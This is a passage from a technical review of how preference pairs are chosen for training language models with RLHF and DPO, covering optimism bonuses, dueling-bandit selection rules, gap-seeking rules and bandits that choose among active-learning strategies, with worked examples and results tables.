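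Their corrected bonus lowers the probability of rejected responses in ways that provably favour rarely sampled responses. With a Llama 3 model, the bonus's three versions won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model. Iterative DPO won 73.1%, XPO won 72.4%, and two similar methods, VPO and SELM, won 71.6% and 74.2% respectively. These differences are no larger than the variation that Xie and colleagues warned about.

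The bonus helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts. They trained policies on the remaining 12,000 and gave each policy 16 attempts at every problem in three separate tests. Policies trained with the bonus solved 62% to 63% of problems on average, compared with 57% for DPO. This supports the idea that exploration matters most when ordinary samples seldom contain a good answer. However, a program checked the answers during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about saving human labels.

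### When optimism leads to the wrong comparisons

Encouraging the policy to try uncertain responses doesn't ensure that labellers compare the right ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* shows this with two examples, each with three possible responses and no prompts.

In one example, response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed comparison policy that mostly gives A, but samples both responses for labelling from the current policy. The first pair has a 4/9 chance of omitting A. If it does, the bonus favours B and C because their rewards relative to A are unknown. The labeller then keeps comparing B with C, and those labels give no information about A.

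If the maximum reward is ten times β, the policy now gives A less than 0.005% of the time. There is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least half a point below the best J for about 11,000 rounds.

Hybrid sampling avoids this failure but can fail in another way. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a terrible response, while the current policy gives either a good one or a slightly better one. The policy's response wins almost every comparison, so the labels never show which of the two is better. The proven harm is much smaller here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64.

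The proposed remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and to measure the optimism bonus against the current policy. The comparison policy then improves along with the policy being trained, so its responses remain worth comparing.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall in J over T rounds. Regret grows at most as

T^((β + 1) / (β + 2))

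multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the other quantities. The exponent is 0.5 when β is 0, about 0.52 when β is 0.1, and 0.67 when β is 1. Earlier methods had bounds that grew only as √T, but with factors that could be exponential in the maximum reward divided by β. The new method accepts slightly slower learning in the long run to avoid a potentially enormous delay at the start.

One of the polynomial factors is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the bound has no practical use for language models. The paper has no experiments and leaves extending the theory to prompts for future work.

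It is also unclear whether optimism is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) pairs a response from the current best policy with one from the reference model, as XPO does, but obtains its guarantees without a bonus.

### Sampling can also change the result

Some recent theory suggests planning the sampling before the policy starts to change. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chooses how often to sample each kind of pair based on how much uncertainty the labels would leave and how much that uncertainty matters to the final policy. The ideal plan depends on the final policy, which is not known in advance, so the method uses the reference model instead. This is reasonable because the KL penalty keeps the two close, and the paper proves that the substitution worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence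 of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that a well-designed sampler, computed once before training, can give all later on-policy rounds nearly the best possible coverage.

The choice of sampler can also affect which policy training produces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an exact solution for IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. The solution raises or lowers each response's probability according to its average win rate against the sampled responses.

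Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If the sampler produces 80% B and 10% each of A and C, A's average win rate is 81% and C's is 35%. If it produces 80% C and 10% each of A and B, A's rate falls to 46% and C's rises to 49%, so C now ranks above A even though people's preferences haven't changed. This reversal can't happen if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because a response with a higher reward then has a better chance against every opponent. The sampler still affects how much more probable the better response becomes.

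*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly finds that, in DPO, the range and quality of sampled responses affect both the solution and the speed of learning. Two samplers can therefore lead to different policies even with unlimited labels, and comparing them only by how many labels they save would miss this difference.

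## Do dueling-bandit rules pick better pairs than chance?

Double Thompson sampling and several related rules come from research on dueling bandits. They have strong theoretical guarantees, but in the broadest direct comparison they picked worse pairs for training a policy than random selection did. Rules that favor pairs with a wide gap in quality did much better. But 30 other language models wrote the responses in that comparison, so the results may not apply to a policy trained on its own responses.

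In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and finds out only about the options it tries. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. A contextual dueling bandit also shows the learner some information, the context, before each choice. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the options are the possible responses. (A bandit can also treat whole selection rules as its options, which is a different problem.)

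### What regret measures

Bandit researchers usually judge a learner by its regret. Liu and colleagues define the regret of one comparison as

R = P(y* beats y₁) + P(y* beats y₂) − 1

where y* is the best possible response. If both responses are as good as y*, each probability is 0.5 and the regret is zero. If y* would beat y₁ 60% of the time and y₂ 90% of the time, the regret is 0.5. Replacing y₂ with a second response that loses to y* only 60% of the time cuts the regret to 0.2. A learner with low total regret must therefore stop showing weak responses.

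This aim makes sense when the labeller is also a user. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses to compare, and both should be good because the user wants an answer. With paid labellers, poor responses do no harm as long as the labels improve the final policy. Liu and colleagues note that a regret-minimising rule can do badly in the second case, because it may keep testing responses already known to be good instead of others that might be better.

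### Three rules, step by step

The three rules below use the range of plausible rewards, r̄ − βs to r̄ + βs. In the earlier example with four answers and β = 1, C's range is 0.37 to 3.63. A and B are fixed at 2 and D at −2 because their rewards don't vary across the reward heads.

- Double Thompson sampling, described earlier, pairs the top responses from two random draws of the rewards. Here each draw takes every response's reward from within its range instead of using one head's scores. In the example, the pair includes C five times in six and is otherwise A-B. It never includes D.
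- MaxMinLCB works out the lowest plausible probability that each response beats each of the others. It takes the response whose worst result is best, then adds the opponent that gives this response its worst result. A, B and C tie with a worst result of 0.16, and the final pair is always A-C or B-C.
- InfoMax, as noted earlier, also picks A-C or B-C. The plausible win probabilities run from 0.16 to 0.84 for A-C and only from 0.91 to 0.996 for C-D.

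The first two rules aim for low regret. InfoMax aims only to reduce uncertainty, whatever the quality of the responses.

### What the theory assumes about the pool

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove that a learner can need a limited number of labels however long it runs. Each round of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt and draw one response, y₂, uniformly from all possible responses.
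2. Find the response y₁ with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward gap over y₂.
3. Measure the uncertainty about that gap. If it is below a threshold, skip the label and leave the policy unchanged.
4. Otherwise, draw a new y₁ from the current policy, get a label and update the policy.

Ignoring logarithms, total regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of labels is at most of order d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between a best response and any worse one. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds or possible responses. The regret counts only y₁, not the random y₂, on the grounds that a user keeps the better response.

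The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the learner knows Δ well enough to set the threshold, and that the set of responses is fixed. Training changes how y₁ is drawn, but y₂ is still drawn uniformly from the whole set. For a language model, a uniform draw would be a meaningless string of tokens. The bound is also far too large to use as an estimate. Ji and colleagues note that the smallest reward gap in the UltraFeedback dataset is 0.5 on a ten-point scale, or 0.05 on the proof's scale. With 4,096 features, d²/Δ² is about 6.7 billion labels.

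The practical version, ADPO, works through an existing dataset of labelled pairs. It uses the dataset's label only when the gap in implicit reward is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. On UltraFeedback, ADPO used 16,000 labels, compared with 62,000 for DPO. It averaged 65.9 on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, while DPO averaged 62.8, but it did slightly worse than DPO on two chat benchmarks. On a smaller dataset, ADPO used 3,652 labels instead of 6,751 and scored higher than DPO on average.

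The choice of pairs probably contributed little to these savings. When ADPO did not use the model's own predictions as labels, it needed 34,000 human labels and scored 62.9. About three-quarters of those predictions were correct. Plain DPO had nearly stopped improving on the three tests after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, so a developer could have saved about as many labels by stopping early. Ji and colleagues did not test random selection combined with predicted labels, and they acknowledge that their proof does not cover ADPO.

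Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompt as well as the responses. They value a response by its chance of beating a random one. For each prompt, they make an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every response's value, take the highest of each, and pick the prompt where these two numbers differ most. If the numbers are 0.90 and 0.85 for one prompt and 0.70 and 0.40 for another, they pick the second. The labeller then compares that prompt's most promising response with a random one.

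The loss on the worst prompt provably shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T labels. The proof requires a fixed set of prompts and responses, free choice among the prompts, and rewards that vary smoothly between similar cases.

In Mehta and colleagues' language-model version, the current policy generates the candidates for one side of each pair and the other side comes from the starting model, so only one side changes as the policy is trained. They tested the method on three models of up to eight billion parameters, with an OpenAI model as the labeller. It usually beat random selection late in training, but they describe the results as noisy and could do only a few repeated runs. The method chooses prompts and responses together, so the results don't show which choice helped.

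*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) offers the theory closest to the case of a changing policy. Its learner generates both trajectories in each comparison, one from a new policy and one from an older policy, so the pool of trajectories changes during training. Feng and Fu prove a bound on total regret that grows as √T, where T is the number of comparisons, so the bound on the average shortfall halves when T quadruples. The bound also depends on the length of the task and the complexity of the functions the learner chooses from. One of these factors, the Bellman eluder dimension, is roughly the number of times the learner can predict badly in a new situation after fitting all the earlier ones.

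Feng and Fu assume that the set of candidate functions contains the true long-run values, and that calculating values one step further back in time from any function in the set gives another function in the set. They don't require rewards to be linear. Their method also has to sample from the exact distribution over plausible functions. Liu and colleagues consider this intractable for nearly all reward models built on large language models, which is why practical methods use ensembles.

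### A comparison with random selection

Melikidze and colleagues compared the three dueling-bandit rules with random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Thirty models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The experiment then went through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. An ensemble of 20 reward heads estimated a range of plausible rewards for each of the 30 responses to a prompt.
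2. A selection rule picked two responses.
3. A large Qwen model scored both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the one with the higher average won.
4. The ensemble trained on the labels so far.

Once every prompt had a labelled pair, Melikidze and colleagues used the pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO. They separately trained a new reward model on the same pairs.

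They also introduced two gap-seeking rules, based on the hypothesis that the quality gap between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the response with the highest reward in one random draw with the response with the lowest reward in another. In the four-answer example, it always pairs D with one of the others. DeltaUCB, the optimistic-gap rule described earlier, picks C-D.

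Three simpler methods served as further baselines. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The original UltraFeedback method has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen uses no judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better.

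The policy gains below are averages over four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The reward-model gains are from RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model identifies good responses. Both use a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model scored 0.506 on the four-benchmark average and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average scores.

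| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain | Winner's score | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
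| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, all three dueling-bandit rules produced significantly worse policies than random selection, and both gap-seeking rules significantly better ones. The same was true on three other sets of prompts. Much of the gap-seeking rules' lead comes from the chat benchmark, but without it DRTS and DeltaUCB still gained 0.083 and 0.067, versus 0.036 for random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

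The reward-model results are less clear. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did significantly worse than random selection. InfoMax led by 0.019, just short of the threshold. It had a significant lead on two of the other sets of prompts but did much worse than random selection on the largest. DRTS and DeltaUCB had significant leads in the table. But when Melikidze and colleagues ran each rule with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's single result. They had tuned the rules separately for policies and reward models, so different settings might explain the drop. The policy gains held up better in the same repeated runs, at 0.114 and 0.101.

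The advantage also depends heavily on using DPO. With IPO, random selection gained 0.123, DRTS 0.158 and DeltaUCB 0.126. With SimPO, another relative of DPO, the gains were 0.166, 0.181 and 0.175 respectively. Results with these two algorithms varied between seeds by 0.011 and 0.015, so most of the remaining leads could be due to chance. InfoMax did worst with IPO, where the policy's score on school mathematics fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

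### Why two strong responses teach a policy little

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB worked as their designers intended. Their winners scored higher than those of any other method except MaxMin, but their losers scored nearly as high. The average gap between winner and loser was 0.27 points for double Thompson sampling and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 for random selection and 2.78 for DRTS.

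A formula in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) helps explain why this matters. In a simplified model of DPO, a single labelled pair changes the policy's parameters by

η β σ(−m) δ

where η is the learning rate, m is the winner's current lead in implicit reward and δ is the difference between the two responses' features. Two strong answers to the same question often have a lot in common, so δ tends to be small. The label is also less reliable. When two responses are almost equally good, repeated labels push the policy in opposite directions and mostly cancel out.

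InfoMax favoured small, older models because their responses varied unpredictably in quality. The winning responses in its pairs had the lowest average score in the table, so the policy mostly learned to prefer one mediocre response to another.

Double Thompson sampling also produced the worst final policy of three rules that Liu and colleagues tested on a changing pool. It did well in an earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, but there the labels trained only a reward model. Dueling-bandit rules may therefore do poorly when the policy is trained on the same pairs that go to the labeller. The DeepMind algorithm largely avoids this overlap.

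### Close pairs or wide gaps?

The success of gap-seeking rules seems to contradict the statistical argument that labels on close pairs are the most informative. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends small-gap pairs for DPO because they give more information and stronger gradients. ADPO similarly collects labels only on close pairs.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different gaps. Melikidze and colleagues report gaps in the judge's scores, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* and ADPO use gaps in the policy's implicit reward. Every implicit gap starts at zero. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that every pair therefore starts with the same DPO weight, however far apart the judge's scores are. At the start of training, a pair that the judge scores 4.8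 and 2.0 has a wide gap in quality and no gap in implicit reward, so it meets both sides' criteria.

The two sides also define a useful label differently. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy's implicit gap is still zero. For pairs whose features differ by the same amount, the next table shows how much information a label gives about the size of the true reward gap, p(1 − p), and how much it moves the policy in the right direction on average, p − 1/2.

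| True reward gap | Chance that the better response wins, p | Information, p(1 − p) | Average push, p − 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The widest pair gives less than a fifth as much information as the closest pair but pushes the policy nine times as strongly. Close pairs are better for measuring rewards precisely. A developer who uses DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, mainly needs to move the policy, and wide pairs do that better.

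Studies still disagree about how much the gap between winner and loser contributes. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), keeping the same winning response but using a worse loser improved results by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, which suggests that a good winner matters more than a wide gap. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* results suggest the opposite, because double Thompson sampling had better winners than DRTS but led to a much worse policy.

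The two results may be consistent if a wider gap helps only up to a point. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table, methods with an average gap below 0.6 points gained about 0.02, and those with a gap near 1 gained about 0.04. Methods with gaps from 1.6 to 3.3 gained between 0.11 and 0.14, but the gain did not rise with the gap within that range. If the narrow gaps in the other study were already moderately wide, widening them would have added little.

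The best choice may also depend on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) recommends giving less weight to the widest gaps when most gaps are small and the rankings are reliable. When gaps are generally large, it recommends keeping more of the wide ones to make up for weak or wrongly ordered close pairs.

### Are wide gaps available when the policy writes the responses?

The gap-seeking rules chose from an unusually varied pool, since very small and very large models answered the same prompts. Melikidze and colleagues tested how much this mattered by restricting the pool for DRTS. With all 30 models, the policy gained 0.112. With only the 15 largest (at least 27 billion parameters each), it gained 0.017, less than random selection had gained from the full pool. With only the five largest and five smallest, it gained 0.090.

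A gap-seeking rule needs bad responses to choose from, and a single policy's responses to one prompt probably vary less in quality than those of 30 models. They may vary even less as training removes the worst ones. In the four-answer example, once the policy stops producing D, DRTS picks each remaining pair exactly as often as double Thompson sampling does, and DeltaUCB makes the same choices as InfoMax and MaxMinLCB.

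Sampling more responses widens the reward gap between the best and worst, but this may not make up for rewards becoming more similar during training. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of 16 differ by 3.5. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the best and worst of 16 differ by 1.1, about the same as a random pair at the start.

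Wide gaps can be rare. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* selects pairs by the gap in a judge's scores, from a pool that includes responses from a separate teacher model. Requiring a gap of at least one point left 148,764 pairs, and requiring at least five left 1,815, about 1% as many. The wide gaps did not come only from the teacher, which wrote the winning response in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest minimums and 35% to 38% at the higher ones. The supply of wide gaps also varies between models. *ξ-DPO*, which measured gaps from the policy's own probabilities, needed a cut-off of 0.45 for one model and 0.90 for another to keep 99.9% of pairs below it.

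No published experiment seems to have tested DRTS or DeltaUCB on a pool that follows the policy. Oh and colleagues looked for wide gaps among the current policy's responses and found no consistent gain, but they measured those gaps by implicit reward, so their pairs may not have differed much in actual quality. PILAF's theorem also favours wide gaps in implicit reward, but PILAF produces them by changing how the policy generates responses.

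Pairing the current policy's response with one from an older version can also create a wide gap, as in Feng and Fu's theory. As with hybrid sampling, the labels stop being informative once the newer response wins almost every time. Replacing the older version with a more recent one narrows the gap again.

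## How does a bandit choose among selection rules, and how well has it done?

No selection rule is best on every dataset, or even throughout a single run, so some researchers let a bandit choose among several rules as labels arrive. These bandits usually avoid the worst rule but rarely beat the best one, and on one image dataset two of them did worse than random selection.

All of this evidence comes from active learning with a fixed pool, mostly for classification, so it applies only indirectly to preference labels. The learner picks a point, such as a photograph or a row of medical data, and the label gives its class. Nobody compares pairs of outputs, and no policy generates the points.

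### No rule wins everywhere

A selection rule that works well on one dataset can do badly on another. In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, Gupta and Lopez (2026) first ran each rule on its own. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on randomly chosen images reached 69.4% accuracy. CoreSet, which spreads its choices across the pool, reached 58.7%, while ProbCover, which favours points that represent many others, reached 71.2%. When the task was to predict diamond prices, CoreSet did best and ProbCover did worst.

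The best rule can also change partway through a run. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Dynamic Ensemble Active Learning* with a procedure that requires knowing all the true labels. At each step, they added each remaining point to the training data in turn, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy on test data to find how much each of four rules would have gained. On ILPD, a set of liver-patient records, rules that pick typical points did best early on, but picking the points whose class was hardest to predict worked better later.

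### Rules as options or as advisers

The simpler formulation treats each rule as one of the bandit's options. EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", gives every rule a weight and picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. The chosen rule selects a point, a person labels it, and the resulting improvement in the classifier is the reward. EXP3 then raises the weight of that rule alone, even if another rule would have selected the same point.

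EXP4 treats the points in the pool as the options, and each rule assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. EXP4 then draws a point from a weighted mixture of the rules' probabilities. Every rule that gave the chosen point some probability gets a share of the credit, so one label can provide information about several rules.

Suppose a bandit uses an uncertainty rule and a density rule to choose among three points, a, b and c. Each rule has a weight w of 1, and the exploration rate γ is 0.3.

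| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rule's advice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Density rule's advice | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average, weighted by w | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Final probability p | 0.45 | 0.205 | 0.345 |

One round then goes as follows:

1. **Mix the advice.** EXP4 multiplies the weighted average by 1 − γ and adds γ/K, where K is the number of points. For a, this gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.45. Every point keeps at least a 10% chance.
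2. **Sample a point.** Suppose the draw is a. A person labels it, the classifier retrains, and the reward is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. **Correct for the sampling.** EXP4 divides the reward by the probability of drawing the point, 0.9 / 0.45 = 2. The other two points get an estimate of zero.
4. **Credit the rules.** Each rule's credit is this estimate times the probability it gave to a. The uncertainty rule gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the density rule gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.
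5. **Update the weights.** EXP4 multiplies each weight by exp(γ × credit / K). The uncertainty rule's weight rises to 1.15 and the density rule's to 1.06, so the uncertainty rule has 52% of the say in the next round.

The division in the third step keeps the estimate right on average. Point a comes up 45% of the time and then gets an estimate of 2, which averages out at its true reward of 0.9. Without the division, a rule would gain credit simply because the points it was most likely to pick came up often. The division also makes the estimates noisy, since a point with a 1% chance of being picked would get an estimate of 90 for the same reward. In *Building Bridges*, Ganti and Gray (2013) treat candidate classifiers as the options instead, and they also warn that such importance-weighted estimates vary widely.

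In practice, a rule's advice can favor its first choice much more strongly than in this example. Pang and colleagues convert each rule's ranking into probabilities with a formula that, at their settings, makes the first choice about 5,500 times as likely as the second. One label then provides information about several rules mainly when those rules share a first choice.

### Where the reward comes from

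The ideal reward would be the classifier's accuracy on typical unseen points. Measuring it takes a labelled test set, but active learning is meant to avoid paying for labels. Much of the work on these bandits has therefore gone into finding a substitute reward.

COMB, the first of them, needs no extra labels. *Online Choice of Active Learning Algorithms* (Baram, El Yaniv and Luz, 2004) proposed rewarding a rule by the entropy of the classifier's predicted classes for the unlabelled points, which is highest when the predictions are evenly divided among the classes.

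This measure can detect a classifier that puts nearly everything in one class, but it can also give a higher score to a less accurate one. In the liver data, one class is about 2.45 times as common as the other, so a perfect classifier would score 0.87 bits, while one that wrongly split its predictions evenly would score the maximum of 1. Hsu and Lin (2015), in *Active Learning by Learning*, found that the measure followed true accuracy closely on diabetes data but poorly on heart-disease data.

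Hsu and Lin's own method, ALBL, estimates accuracy from the labels the bandit has already collected. Simply counting correct predictions on those labeled points would be misleading, because the classifier has trained on them and the rules chose them for being unusual in some way.

For example, suppose a pool has 90 easy points, which the classifier always gets right, and 10 hard ones, which it always gets wrong. Its true accuracy is 90%. If the bandit draws hard points half the time, the classifier will be right on only half of the points drawn. Importance-weighted accuracy corrects this by averaging

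c / (n · q)

over the draws, where c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, n is the size of the pool and q is the probability of drawing that particular point. Each easy point has a probability of 0.5 / 90, so a correct prediction counts as 1.8. Half the draws give 1.8 and half give 0, which averages 0.9, the true accuracy.

The correction works only if every point can be drawn, including those that already have labels. ALBL therefore always includes a rule that picks at random from the entire pool. If that rule picks a labelled point, the bandit reuses the old label instead of requesting a new one.

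Hsu and Lin prove that the estimate is right on average for a fixed classifier. In a real run, the classifier has trained on the same labels that evaluate it, and the weights don't correct for that. This matters most for deep networks. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that such networks almost always classify their training data perfectly. When they do, every c is 1, and the reward depends only on how likely each point was to be drawn.

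ALBL did about as well as the best of its rules when used with a simpler classifier on six small datasets. Hsu and Lin compared it with random selection and three active rules at seven stages of labelling. Against the best rule at each stage, ALBL won 3 comparisons, tied 37 and lost 2. Against the worst, it won 25 and lost none. There were so many ties partly because they ran each experiment only ten times. ALBL also did better than COMB on most of the datasets.

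### Restarting when the best rule changes

COMB and ALBL both use bandit algorithms that aim to do as well as the best single rule over the whole run. Falling short of that standard is called static regret. Pang and colleagues instead use dynamic regret, which compares the bandit with the best rule at each step:

static regret = max over n of Σ y_n(t) − Σ y_π(t)

dynamic regret = Σ [max over n of y_n(t)] − Σ y_π(t)

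Here y_n(t) is the expected reward from following rule n at step t, y_π(t) is the bandit's own expected reward, and the sums run over all steps.

Suppose rule A earns 0.8 per step for 50 steps and 0.2 for the next 50, while rule B does the reverse. Using either rule throughout earns 50, but switching from A to B after step 50 earns 80. A bandit that earns 50 has no static regret and a dynamic regret of 30.

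EXP4 is slow to make that switch because its weights reflect all past rewards. By step 50, rule A has earned 30 more than rule B would have. Rule B then gains 0.6 per step on rule A, so the weights don't even out until step 100, when the run ends. The switch is even slower when rewards shrink. Pang and colleagues found that the accuracy gained from each label falls sharply during a run, so early gains can outweigh later evidence for a different rule.

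The DEAL method runs EXP4 as described above but resets every weight to 1 every ten steps. The weights therefore never depend on results more than ten steps old, but each reset also discards what the earlier results showed about which rules work.

The theory limits how much the rewards can change. The variation budget V is an upper limit on the total change over T steps, counting the largest change in any rule's expected reward at each step:

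Σ max over n of |y_n(t) − y_n(t + 1)| ≤ V

In the example, both rules change by 0.6 once, so V can be as low as 0.6. A reward that drifted by 0.006 at each of 100 steps would use the same budget. Pang and colleagues prove that with the right restart interval,

dynamic regret ≤ C · (A · log N · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where N is the number of rules, A is the smaller of N and the number of points, and C is an unspecified constant. A huge pool therefore doesn't weaken the bound if there are only a few rules. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per step that shrinks as (V/T)^(1/3). If V stays the same, halving this average takes eight times as many steps. If V grows in proportion to T, the average bound never shrinks.

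In the proof, the right restart interval is about (A · log N)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) steps. For four rules, T = 100 steps and a budget of V = 0.6, this gives a restart every 54 steps. An interval of ten steps would suit a budget of about 7.4, equivalent to twelve such switches. Pang and colleagues did not estimate the budget. They chose ten after looking at how long one rule typically stayed ahead of the others.

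The bound also takes the sequence of rewards as given. In active learning, the value of the next label depends on the labels already collected, so a learner that had always followed the best rule would have faced different rewards. The theory also uses accuracy after retraining as the reward, but the experiments use ALBL's importance-weighted estimate.

### DEAL on 13 datasets

Pang and colleagues tested DEAL on 13 datasets with a linear classifier and ran each experiment 200 times. DEAL chose among four rules, one of which was random selection. They compared results at ten stages, from 5% to 50% of the points labelled, which makes 130 comparisons with each rank:

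| DEAL against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Second-best rule | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Third-best rule | 72 | 49 | 9 |
| Worst rule | 127 | 3 | 0 |

DEAL never beat the best single rule and lost to it in about three-quarters of the comparisons. This is a demanding standard, because nobody knows the best rule in advance. DEAL is a good choice for someone who would otherwise pick one of the four rules blindly. It is unclear how often DEAL beat random selection, because the published counts rank the rules by performance without identifying them.

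Restarting helped, as intended, on datasets where the best rule changed. DEAL was compared with three other adaptive methods, ALBL, COMB and DUAL. DUAL is an older method that switches once from a density rule to an uncertainty rule. On the nine datasets where the best rule changed, DEAL won 106 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 124, while ALBL won 66 and lost 53. On the four steadier datasets, DEAL won 37 and lost 35, while ALBL won 56 and lost 15. These totals combine results from ten stages, and each result covers everything up to its stage, so the results overlap and are weaker evidence than the totals suggest.

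### Predicting rewards from context

Restarting discards old evidence without using any pattern in how rewards change. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, try to predict the change. Their method is a contextual bandit whose context is the number of labelled points, so it can learn that one rule pays off early and another late. Before each batch, it gives rule a the score

θ_a · c + γ √(cᵀ C_a⁻¹ c)

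and follows the rule with the highest score. The first term is the predicted reward in context c. The second is larger for rules with little recent evidence, and γ controls its size. The predictions use only the most recent rounds, so old evidence drops out gradually.

The reward is the relative change in performance on a control group, a random sample of labelled points that the classifier doesn't train on. Unlike ALBL, this method doesn't have to estimate accuracy from unusual points, but someone has to label the control group. Yin and colleagues argue that developers need one anyway to check their models.

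The CAAL experiments used four datasets of 583 to 1,502 points each and two selection rules chosen because they behave differently. The rules were K-center, which spreads its choices across the pool, and information diversity. The next table gives results for batches of ten labels. Each score is the average performance over the run, as a percentage of the performance reached with the full training set.

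| Dataset | K-center | Information diversity | ALBL | CAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver patients (ILPD) | 97.11 | 93.20 | 95.43 | 96.22 |
| Letters I and J | 99.12 | 98.56 | 99.51 | 99.53 |
| Australian credit | 98.65 | 99.12 | 98.83 | 99.00 |
| German credit | 96.06 | 96.45 | 96.46 | 96.81 |

Across all five batch sizes, CAAL scored higher than ALBL in 18 of 20 comparisons, by at most 0.8 points. It beat the better of the two single rules in nine of the 20. On the liver and Australian credit data, the better single rule scored higher than CAAL at every batch size. Yin and colleagues did not include random selection or DEAL in these comparisons.

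How often each method followed each rule explains much of the difference. ALBL followed each rule about half the time throughout, showing no sign of learning which was better. CAAL moved towards the better rule but settled only after about 60% of the queries.

One likely reason ALBL has trouble settling on a selection rule is that its reward is based on accuracy itself rather than the improvement in accuracy. If a good label raises accuracy from 85% to 85.1% and a useless one leaves it unchanged, the rewards are 0.851 and 0.85. Noise in the accuracy estimate can easily hide such a small difference.

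### Do the bandits learn which rule is better?

Rewarding improvement does not solve the problem either. *Combining active learning suggestions* compares four bandits on 12 datasets, using the increase in accuracy on a separate labelled test set as the reward. Three of them, including a version of EXP3, chose among six rules in almost the same proportions as a baseline that picked at random. The fourth, Thompson sampling, favoured some rules, and seemed to favour those that worked better, but it produced no better classifiers than the other three.

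The rewards shrink towards zero as the classifier improves, which makes the rules harder to tell apart. The small scale of the rewards may be another reason. One of the bandits adds an uncertainty bonus to each rule's average reward. After 600 of 1,000 labels, shared equally among six rules, the standard formula gives a bonus of about 0.19. If accuracy rises by 30 percentage points over the whole run, the average gain per label is 0.0003. Unless the researcher rescales the rewards, the bonus determines which rule comes next.

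The bandit also had little to learn because four of the six rules performed about equally well. Three of those four pick the point with the least certain prediction, but measure uncertainty in slightly different ways. When there are only two classes, as in half of the datasets, they always pick the same point.

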